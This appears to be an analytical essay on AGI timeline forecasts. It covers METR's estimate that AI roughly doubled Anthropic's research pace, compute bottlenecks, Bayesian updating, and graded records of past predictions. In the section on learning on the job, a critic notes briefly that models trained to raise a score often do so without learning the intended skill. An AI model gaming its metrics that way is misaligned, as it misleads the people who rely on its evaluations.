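Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and long-standing critic of how people interpret benchmarks, wasn't surprised that models did badly on METR's open-ended tasks, but welcomed the tests, according to Newsroom America. Other evidence supports his caution. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures, mostly in programming and mathematics, where companies can check answers automatically and so train models by trial and error. It warns that progress may not have sped up as much in other kinds of work.

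This evidence makes it hard to treat METR's 27-hour figure as a measure of ordinary office work. It weakens forecasts of automated AI research less, if enough of that research can be checked.

### Whether computing power holds research back

Erdil told Patel that he mainly disagrees with Kokotajlo about the "software-only singularity", in which AI keeps improving itself on a roughly fixed stock of computers. He accepts that there is a feedback loop, but doubts that it can last through many tenfold improvements and so produce something like ten years of progress in six months. He doesn't think the evidence justifies giving that outcome a high probability.

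Limited computing power is one reason the loop might stall. An AI can think of a thousand experiments in an afternoon, but the company still has to run them. Suppose 20% of research time goes on experiments that AI can't shorten. Even if AI did everything else instantly, research would go only five times as fast. Making ten years of progress in six months requires a speed-up of 20 times, which is possible only if that share is below 5%.

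More computers would help, but companies can't build them as quickly as they can copy software. According to FRI, the median LEAP expert expected the capacity of the world's largest data centres to grow from 36 gigawatts in 2024 to 92 in 2030. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says overall progress probably won't keep up with the growth in code and experiments, because research has many potential bottlenecks.

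Kokotajlo expects AI to fully automate AI research, more likely than not in 2027, and thinks progress will then probably accelerate a lot. The best reason to agree with him is that the 20% in the example isn't fixed. Researchers with better taste run fewer useless experiments, and AI might learn to get the same information from smaller experiments. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also stresses that METR observed no bottleneck at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration.

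But METR estimated that the speed of Anthropic's progress had only about doubled. In the example, research would already be twice as fast once AI had sped up everything except the experiments by 2.7 times, and the fivefold limit would not yet be noticeable. The evidence from Anthropic is therefore a good reason to believe that the loop has started, but a much weaker reason to believe that it will make progress 20 times faster.

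### Learning on the job and choosing goals

Many AI researchers have doubted that companies can reach general intelligence by scaling up current approaches. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scholarly society, surveyed 475 people, mostly academics, for its 2025 report on the future of AI research. About three quarters thought that scaling up was unlikely or very unlikely to succeed.

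The AAAI respondents may have been right about scaling even if AGI is not far away. Companies keep changing their methods as well as enlarging their models, and reinforcement learning has become far more important since the large language models of 2023. A forecaster can therefore agree with the respondents and still expect the missing ideas soon, especially if AI helps to find them. But expecting to find ideas is a weaker basis for a forecast than already having them, and the two can look the same on a trend line.

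Models may lack the ability to learn a job by doing it. A new employee makes mistakes, remembers the corrections and is much more useful after six months, while a model may have to start each task with little more than its instructions and notes. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel argued for a year and a half that this limitation made models less productive. He still says models are worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't be his video editor. Yet in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he expects superintelligence by 2030.

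He argues that AI only has to be good at AI research, which he thinks is unusually easy to check, and doesn't have to be a good video editor first. Engineers can measure how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen before, or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. He expects automated researchers to make as much progress in a single year as from GPT-3 to GPT-6, and to find better ways for models to learn. Kokotajlo similarly expects models' need for huge amounts of data to "melt away" once research is automated.

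A critic, Cindy Wu, replied that choosing a measure is most of the work. A model trained to raise a score often does so without learning the intended skill, and someone has to design data and tests that prevent this. Patel answers that AI researchers already do this work without being experts in anything else. He and a Princeton student, Jerry Han, compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in basic training than better designs did. The data improved mainly because researchers got better at filtering it and producing artificial examples, and AI might learn to do both.

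This reply is convincing about basic training but less so about deciding which abilities to measure next, and METR's models did poorly at a similar task. The Rundown AI reported that OpenAI's own researchers complained about their agents' judgement. The researchers credited people with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that OpenAI's coding agent had contributed key insights to GPT-6.2 Astra. One of them had "no confidence" that human researchers would keep their advantage in ideas.

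Erdil expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online shop, and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. A forecaster can therefore expect remarkable progress within a year and still have a median of 2040 for full automation. An AI that needed far more practice than a person to beat these games would still lack the kind of learning that Patel considers missing.

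### How long adoption takes

Narayanan and Kapoor call their view "AI as normal technology". They think AI is important, and Narayanan compares its likely effects to those of the Industrial Revolution, but they expect it to spread through the economy slowly, as electricity did. Cities had electric power stations in the 1880s, but American factories didn't get most of the benefit until the 1920s, after they had rearranged their machines and buildings around electric motors.

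Some companies have adopted AI much faster than that. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was earning money at an annual rate of over $2.5 billion nine months after its release, according to Kokotajlo and colleagues. In October the median OpenAI researcher's use of agents was worth $2,400 a day at list prices. But software companies are probably the easiest customers AI will ever have. Their work is already on computers, their staff understand the tools, and they can test a program before anyone relies on it. Hospitals and courts have few of these advantages.

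Slow adoption would delay transformative AI but not HLMI, which only requires that machines be able to do the work. It wouldn't delay the feedback loop much either, since a single AI company could start it by using its own models.

Narayanan and Kokotajlo could therefore both be right for several years, if AI takes over research at a few companies while most workplaces change slowly. Narayanan makes an exception for self-improving AI. If it arrives, he and Kokotajlo would disagree about how much AI that can do research could speed up everything else, and the history of electricity wouldn't settle that question.

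## How earlier forecasts turned out

People who predicted human-level AI for dates that have now passed were too early. Theirs are the only AGI forecasts anyone can score so far, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists a lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Since 2025, most people who predicted AI's test scores and revenue have been too cautious.

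### Machines that could do any job by 1980

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do". Writers usually date the line to 1965, but *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016) traces it to 1960. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep the jobs in which machines had the smallest advantage, such as operating earth-moving equipment or serving customers face to face. He was therefore predicting that machines would be able to do all human work, not that they would do all of it more cheaply than people. In 1980, machines were still far from having that ability.

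The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1959 that a useful artificial brain was about 20 years away. In 1962 he expected an "explosive development in science" around 1978, once machines could design better machines. By 1970 he had moved his date for such a machine to 1994, give or take ten years.

Some of the stories about early optimism are exaggerated. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and the reporter made other mistakes, including calling Alan Turing "Ronald". But Minsky did write in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation, which was still too optimistic. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were a long way off, but people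 rarely quote him. Muehlhauser points out that most early AI papers contain no predicted dates, perhaps because researchers who doubted rapid progress had less reason to write about it.

A 1972 poll is a better guide to what the field believed. Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, reported the answers of 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near machine intelligence. About 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later than that. The first two groups, nearly six in ten, were too early, but the others could still be right. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, notes that the median answer of about 50 years was longer than in almost every later survey. However, the poll offered only a few options, so someone who expected it to take 35 years might have chosen 50.

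### Always twenty years away

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tested the old joke that human-level AI is always 20 years away. They used 95 predictions made since 1950, each reduced to a single date. About a third of the predictions they attributed to experts were for 16 to 25 years ahead. Predictions by non-experts followed almost the same pattern, as did 15 predictions that had already failed. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise added nothing. They also found little support for the idea that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

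The finding about experts came from a spreadsheet error. According to AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, the column that Armstrong and Sotala took to identify experts recorded how each prediction had been made. Good and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, among others, counted as experts in some entries and non-experts in others. Armstrong and Sotala accept the correction. When Armstrong sorted the predictions again, 54% of those by AGI researchers were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% for other AI researchers, 47% for futurists and 13% for everyone else. A forecaster's field therefore seems to matter, but the group most likely to predict AGI in about 20 years is also the one most committed to building it.

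In the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, the median wait for high-level machine intelligence nearly halved between 2016 and 2023. The respondents were therefore reacting to something, whether or not they reacted correctly. If forecasters always named a date 20 years ahead, we could learn nothing about AI from their dates, but recent forecasts haven't followed that pattern.

### Radiologists and the claims for 2025

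In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts this as a miss, since the number of American radiologists grew by 17% between 2014 and 2023. Hinton's conclusion about jobs was clearly wrong, but that growth doesn't show whether he was also wrong that software would become better at radiologists' work.

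AI Forecast Ledger counts three company leaders' forecasts for 2025 as misses. Elon Musk said in 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human the following year. In March 2025 Dario Amodei expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and Sam Altman expected AI agents to join the workforce that year. Of the five forecasts the ledger had settled by September 2026, the only success was a prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which Eliezer Yudkowsky had backed in a bet against Paul Christiano.

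AI Forecast Ledger deliberately collects the "loudest" predictions, so its 20% success rate is weak evidence about forecasters in general. *2025 in AI predictions* also found that most of the predictions it graded were too optimistic, but it warns that people who make striking short-term predictions tend to expect AI to be impressive.

Grading predictions by their deadlines also hides how late the predicted events were. One forecaster gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025, and OpenAI announced a solution in September 2026. Another predicted a score of 75% on a test called Humanity's Last Exam by the end of 2025. The best model had scored 37% by then, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 74% in November 2026. Both predictions failed, but planning around them would have left someone better prepared than dismissing them.

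### Eighteen months of underestimates

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, checked 18 months of forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Todd had made his forecasts as a member of the LEAP panel, and he had expected more progress than most panelists on the two tests at the top of the table.

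| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, research-level mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, competitive programming | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | LEAP: 3 hours (public) to 3.5 hours (superforecasters) by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours in May 2026 |
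| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

The time-horizon forecasts were out of date almost at once. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and METR published a new figure on 8 May, three days before the survey closed.

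Todd gives two reasons for his own mistakes. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and he didn't know whether this would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how test scores rise. Doubling a score of 2% adds only two points, but the same rate of improvement later takes it from 10% to 20%. A forecast that adds the same number of points each year will be far too low once the score begins to climb.

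Todd did better on other questions. He predicted an 80% time horizon of six hours by the end of 2026, which seemed on track in October, but his forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies may turn out too high.

Company leaders were the main group to err in the other direction, but Todd thinks only slightly. He suggests that if they said something would happen in six months, it usually happened in six to 18. This is a rough impression based only on short forecasts, so it is hard to know how to apply it to longer ones. For example, the laboratory heads' five-year forecast for AGI ran to April 2030. Todd's rule fits two corrections equally well. If the heads tend to be up to a year late however far ahead they forecast, the latest date becomes April 2031. If things take up to three times as long as they say, it becomes April 2040.

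### Mathematics arrived decades early

The largest error Todd found was in forecasts about mathematics. In ESPAI's December 2024 round, the median date for AI solving a problem of Millennium Prize rank was about 2054. OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem came less than two years later. The previous round's answer had implied about 2050, and although the two rounds had different samples, there is no sign that researchers saw the breakthrough coming.

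On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The community behind Lean, a language for writing proofs that computers can check, certified it the next day. In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala had used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem nobody could predict a solution date for, because solving it needed an insight rather than a known amount of work.

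The LEAP panel seems to have done much better than ESPAI's respondents. Murphy and colleagues reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. This was an easier target because helping would be enough. A median date can also make a forecast look worse than it was, because even a perfect forecaster should see half of all events happen before their median dates. Forecasters should instead be judged by the probability they gave to an early solution.

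We can estimate this by assuming that the chance is the same every year. A 60% chance over 15 years is then about 6% a year. A 50% chance over the 30 years from the end of 2024 is 2.3% a year, or about 4% by September 2026. On this assumption, both groups would have been about equally surprised, even though the two surveys' dates look very different. Todd himself had given a 7% chance of a solution by the end of 2027. Events with a 7% chance do happen, so one such miss doesn't prove that a forecaster is badly calibrated, but a miss is harder to excuse when it is one of a series in the same direction.

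A few people foresaw AI's progress in mathematics. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted world-class AI mathematicians within a year or so. The AI critic Gary Marcus called this "pure fantasy", but he had correctly predicted that no single AI system would complete more than four of a list of difficult tasks by the end of 2025.

### How closely events followed AI 2027

The AI 2027 scenario is easier to check than most AI forecasts because it contains many numbers. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared each number with what had happened and estimated that progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In July, Lifland and Kokotajlo raised the estimate to about 75%, based on a preliminary analysis.

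Individual predictions varied widely in accuracy around the average. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best score reached only 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion at the end of 2025, slightly more than the scenario's $18 billion. The average also depends on how it is calculated. Lifland and Kokotajlo got 65% by first grouping the predictions into categories, but the plain average of all the predictions was already 75% in February.

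If progress had continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, the runaway progress it predicted for 2027 would have lasted from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, it would have lasted from about August 2027 to the end of 2028. In November, Lifland and colleagues used METR's estimates to calculate that AI was speeding up AI research as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later. This is only one measure, but it is the most important one for their argument.

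Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own work and chose how to score and combine the predictions. Still, 75% is a good result for a scenario built around the most likely year, since delays are more common than early arrivals. The scenario was also closer than the forecasts of most people who thought it absurdly fast. But the predictions checked so far are mostly about the period before AI research is automated. The scenario's most important claim, that automated research leads to superintelligence within about a year, can't be checked yet.

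### Whether being right about tests earns trust on AGI

Correctly predicting AI's test scores may not make someone a reliable forecaster of AGI. The best data for checking this come from a 2022 tournament in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made predictions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to the AI outcomes that occurred.

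| What happened | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| AI's score on MMLU (a broad exam) | 25% | 7.2% |
| AI's score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. How much this favours the experts depends on whether the four results are independent. If they are, we can multiply the probabilities in each column, and the experts' forecasts fit the results about 65 times better. If all four results come from one surprise, the rapid improvement of language models, it is fairer to compare the averages (24.6% and 9.7%), and the experts' forecasts fit only 2.5 times better. The second figure is probably closer to the truth, since the same few models did well on all the tests.

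The experts' advantage also disappeared in other fields. Climate experts expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts seem to have expected more from technology in general, which helped them on AI and hurt them on climate. Across all questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual experts and superforecasters were no more accurate than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

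The groups' forecasting records can't settle their large disagreement about AGI. Hadshar reports that superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, while domain experts gave 9%, although only five domain experts answered. The Forecasting Research Institute found that participants' accuracy on the short-range questions barely correlated with their views on long-term catastrophic risks.

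A survey that asked 421 people to forecast AI progress in 2025 is a more direct test. Epoch AI reports that the median participant predicted a score of 40% on FrontierMath, where the result was 40.7%, and 62% on a cybersecurity test, where the result was 82%. Participants who expected high-level machine intelligence after 2030 were slightly more accurate than those who expected it sooner, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

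This makes sense if people disagree about what the tests mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, who could agree about next year's scores but differ by decades about AGI, because Erdil thought high scores were weaker evidence that AI could do real jobs. Superforecasters raised a similar doubt about a test of forecasting. Their median date for AI beating the test's human standard was 2028, earlier than the experts' 2030. But according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, many of them thought an early win would be due in large part to the test's design, such as its many questions about weather, sport and share prices.

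Accurate past forecasts of AI test scores are a reason to trust someone's forecast of the next test. Trusting their forecast of AGI also requires evidence that they are right about how test scores translate into work.

### What the misses have in common

The choice of questions biases the record in both directions. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of a collection of 65 published forecasts came from three groups: the first AI scientists, a close circle of futurists in the 1990s, and the people one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Recent scorecards have the opposite bias, partly because researchers design tests that current models fail, which leaves scores far more room to rise than to fall. Todd's also covers a period in which progress had sped up.

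Over a longer period the record is more mixed. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed the 32 milestones in the 2016 ESPAI survey in 2023 and judged that experts had got the overall pace "just right". Planned Obsolescence, however, concluded that the progress of language models in 2022 and 2023 had surprised most experts. An analysis of Metaculus forecasts for Open Philanthropy found that forecasters had underestimated test scores but overestimated the growth of computing power and, to a lesser extent, economic measures.

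Forecasters have been much better at predicting AI's wider effects on the economy. Most didn't expect it to have changed GDP or employment much by now, and Todd, who agreed with them, confirms that it hasn't. Participants in the 2025 survey even overestimated public concern. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

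Revenue is the exception, since even people who expected rapid progress underestimated it. In the same survey, the median forecast for the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. This hardly conflicts with the small effect on GDP, because even the $100 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic were earning by July 2026 is only about a third of 1% of the American economy, and revenue can double several times before it is noticeable in national statistics.

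Someone who reacted to the missed test scores by moving every AI forecast earlier would therefore have made their employment forecasts worse. It would be safer to correct each kind of forecast by its own record and to allow for more uncertainty in all of them. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked people for ranges that they were 90% sure would contain the right answer. On one question, about how AI would rank in a programming contest, the ranges were so narrow and so far apart that at most half of them could be right. In *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, Carlini found the same overconfidence on every question, although people could give ranges as wide as 0% to 100%.

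## What evidence would move the estimates

Forecasters changed their dates repeatedly in 2025 and 2026, sometimes in opposite directions within a year. How much new evidence should change an estimate depends on how much more likely that evidence would be if AGI were near than if it were far off. Bayes' rule uses that comparison to update the probability.

### Updating with odds

A 40% chance of AGI by 2030 means odds of 40 to 60, or 2 to 3. To take account of a new result, multiply the odds by the likelihood ratio:

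new odds = old odds × P(result, given AGI by 2030) / P(result, given no AGI by 2030).

If the result is four times as likely when AGI is near as when it is far off, the odds go from 2 to 3 up to 8 to 3, and the probability rises from 40% to about 73%. If it is only 1.2 times as likely, the odds become 2.4 to 3, and the probability rises to just 44%. Even an astonishing result leaves the odds almost unchanged if people who expect AGI late expected it too.

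An expected result should change estimates only slightly. Suppose a new model has a 95% chance of breaking some record if AGI is near and an 80% chance if it isn't. Someone who thinks there is a 40% chance that AGI is near should expect the record to be broken with 86% probability. Their estimate should rise to 44% if it is broken and fall to 14% if it isn't. Weighted by how likely each outcome is, the two new estimates average 40%. After the proofs of autumn 2026, another proof of a famous theorem should therefore barely change anyone's date for AGI, while a whole year without one should change it much more.

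People can multiply likelihood ratios only if the pieces of evidence are independent. Two independent results with a ratio of four each would raise someone's estimate from 40% to 91%. If the second result merely repeats the first, the estimate should rise only to 73%. Evidence about AI companies is easy to count twice, because a company's staff surveys, its published safety documents and an outsider's review of its records may all describe the same few models.

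### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The main recent case is METR's assessment of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. METR's staff did the equivalent of about two and a half people's full-time work over eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, training computation, headcount and the use of AI. They didn't ask to try the unreleased models, as Brinsa notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

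METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores understated how good its models were, which would exaggerate the recent rise, or its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies'. Overall, METR judged that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, but it wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

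METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It thought other factors had probably contributed to the first speed-up in late 2025, but was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR also saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further.

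Outsiders can't check most of this. METR says Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to treat METR's conclusion as the evidence, and ask how likely METR would be to reach it if AI were not speeding up research much. METR took no payment from Anthropic. It disclosed that one team member had turned down a job offer from the company, and that criticising the redactions could lead to METR losing access in future. The team also didn't fully agree about the findings. None of this suggests the conclusion is wrong, but the conclusion is weaker evidence than the data would have been.

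The case also shows why setting a threshold in advance may not settle an argument. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold that is met if progress reaches twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the company's private estimate was just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. METR's uncertainty range is too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR concluded that the models of mid-July had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

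### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

Cotra (2026) says in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling researchers' pace. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the redacted evidence.

Her calculation separates the progress that comes from more training computation from the progress that comes from better methods. If training computation grows no faster than before, better methods have to supply all of the extra progress. Let a be the old rate of progress from computation and s the old rate from methods. For the total to double, methods have to improve at a rate of a + 2s, so

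required speed-up in methods = 2 + a / s.

Methods have to improve three times as fast if the two used to contribute equally, or 2.5 times as fast if methods used to contribute two thirds of all progress. Cotra also gets 2.5 to 3, but widens the range to between 2 and 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, research speed is proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of computing power. If computing power for experiments doesn't grow any faster, labour has to rise by a factor of between 4 and 9, which is the square of the speed-up.

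Finally, faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. The human staff grows at much the same rate as before, so AI's help has to keep increasing to hold the new pace. Cotra guesses that after several months, labour would need to have increased about tenfold, as if each researcher had ten working days for every calendar day. Replacing each researcher with a team of ten wouldn't be nearly as good, because the team would have to coordinate, and she doubts that Anthropic could have sped up its research this much however many people it hired.

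The method squares its input, so small errors become large. The table applies the same steps to other speed-ups, on the assumption that computation and methods contributed equally in the past. It leaves out the allowance for ideas getting harder to find.

| Speed-up of overall progress due to AI | Speed-up in methods | Increase in labour |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.6 times |
| 1.4 | 1.8 | 3.2 times |
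| 1.7 | 2.4 | 5.8 times |
| 2 | 3 | 9 times |
| 3 | 5 | 25 times |

The range that wouldn't surprise METR therefore covers almost a tenfold difference in how much AI is helping the researchers.

Anthropic may also have given its researchers more computing power for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth only in the computation used for *training*. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that if AI made researchers more productive, the company had a strong incentive to expand their experiments in proportion. In Cotra's simple model, a threefold increase in both labour and experiments would then be enough to explain the acceleration, instead of a ninefold increase in labour alone. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of the acceleration was less than half. AI may deserve some credit for the extra experiments too, if it made them worth running. But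 the contribution of computing power still matters for future progress, because computers are harder to add than copies of a model.

Cotra notes that her estimate of ten is close to the twelvefold increase that Anthropic's staff informally report, but this match is weaker support than it seems. In May, METR (2026) judged an earlier survey of Anthropic staff to be poor evidence because the sample was small, the framing was flawed, and people find such questions hard to answer accurately. In early 2025, a METR experiment had found that developers took 19% longer when they used AI. By February 2026, METR (2026) thought AI was probably helping developers more than it had in early 2025, but its newer data were too distorted to show how much more. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this increase, Thomas Kwa of METR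 (2026) calculated that coding agents alone must have made researchers more than twice as effective, provided that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree.

Before METR's assessment came out, Ryan Greenblatt wrote in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that he would radically shorten his timelines if he came to believe that AI was as useful to Anthropic as having its employees do everything four times faster. He thought this very unlikely. Cotra's estimate is well above that fourfold threshold, but the threefold increase implied by growing experiments is below it.

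### Why the AI Futures Project revised

Lifland and colleagues calculated that if METR was right about the doubling and about AI's share of it, AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. In forecasts they had published less than three months earlier, their model of AI progress put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive on the team.

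They then estimated the date of a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in several ways.

| Method | Estimated date of SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rate of improvement in choosing and interpreting experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in AI's help that Anthropic's staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
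| Extend the growth in AI's help for each extra point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Run the full model and keep only the simulated futures that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |

Keeping only the matching futures is a way of updating by odds, because settings that made the speed-up likely survive more often than settings that made it unlikely. But it assumes that at least some version of the model is right. Suppose someone had given a 10% chance that the model was badly wrong, in a way that made such a speed-up 40% likely. After seeing the speed-up, they should think the model is slightly more likely to be wrong (10% × 40% = 4%) than right (90% × 4% = 3.6%). Lifland and colleagues looked for a flaw and came to no strong conclusion. Their final forecast, some point in 2027, is more cautious than the model's February. When they set AI's speed-up of progress in May to a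 factor of 1.2, the model's date moved later, because the growth since then looked less steep.

The dates in the table agree quite well, but most of the methods start from Anthropic's own figures. If those figures are misleading, most of the dates are wrong.

### Shorter timelines without an explosion

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) asks readers to separate two conclusions that people drew from METR's assessment. The first is that AI will soon take over AI research. The second is that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence. Davidson thinks the findings are strong evidence for early automation but only moderate evidence for an intelligence explosion.

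Davidson divides the feedback loop into three links: from better AI to more research labour, from labour to total research effort, and from effort back to better AI.

Better AI now seems to supply much more labour than Davidson had thought, because a moderate rise in the capabilities index came with a large rise in labour.

Whether the labour adds much to the total effort is less certain. Some economists hold that computing power for experiments strictly limits research, so extra labour alone makes little difference. Progress has already doubled, and Davidson thinks this rules out that view. But computing power could still become the limit later, which he always thought more plausible. Some better methods may also work only on larger models, so a company that couldn't train such models would never benefit.

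The last link, from effort to better AI, looks slightly stronger than before because some recent progress came from unusually easy improvements, such as those from reinforcement learning. A reader who doubts that AI caused the speed-up has more reason to put weight on this link, since the extra progress needs another explanation.

Davidson concludes that the loop still may or may not lead to an explosion, and is less confident of one than the AI Futures Project. In a later version, Davidson adds that many people had made the opposite mistake: they moved their dates without noticing that an explosion had also become more likely.

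The distinction matters most for dates beyond the automation of research. Suppose it would take four years at the old pace to get from SAR to AI that beats top experts at all mental work. Davidson expects automated research to go two to three times as fast even if it never accelerates further, which would shorten the wait to 16 to 24 months. In an explosion, it might be a few months. Two people who both expect SAR in late 2027 could therefore disagree about whether this more general AI arrives in 2028 or 2029.

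### Whether people overreacted

Mowshowitz accepts that forecasts should have shifted to earlier dates, but worries that some people now expect full superintelligence in 2027. He puts the chance of SAR in 2027 at somewhat below 50%, and says it would be surprising but not shocking if companies went ahead without any slowdown and still had nothing close to it by the end of 2028.

Mowshowitz also thinks that much of what METR reported was already known. Six weeks before METR's assessment, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 had put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, and a later document had put it at about 1.7. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. METR's 1.9 is close to 1.7 but far from 1.15, so it should change Greenblatt's view more than that of someone who had already accepted the 1.7 figure. An overdue revision is still worth making, as Mowshowitz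 says.

The odds formula gives a rough test of whether a revision is too large. A reader who raises the probability of SAR arriving by the end of 2027 from 15% to 55% implies a likelihood ratio of about seven. Since no result can be more than 100% likely, that ratio requires METR's findings to have had at most about a one in seven chance of occurring if SAR doesn't arrive by then. That assumption is consistent with the AI Futures Project's August model but not with Anthropic's own documents.

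The index can also be read in other ways. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that it fitted well with a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos model, followed by progress at 1.63 times the old pace. A jump from a larger model doesn't repeat every month, so this reading leaves less acceleration to extrapolate. dprkay, who is anonymous, thinks METR is probably right that the pace has now doubled, but that it was closer to 1.5 times the old pace for much of 2026. The error bars are also wide enough that the pattern could be noise. Epoch AI had earlier found that a sudden change from one straight trend to a steeper one fitted its measures best, and that reasoning models seemed to be the cause. Reasoning models came from a change in how companies train models, which would have sped up progress even if AI had done none of the research.

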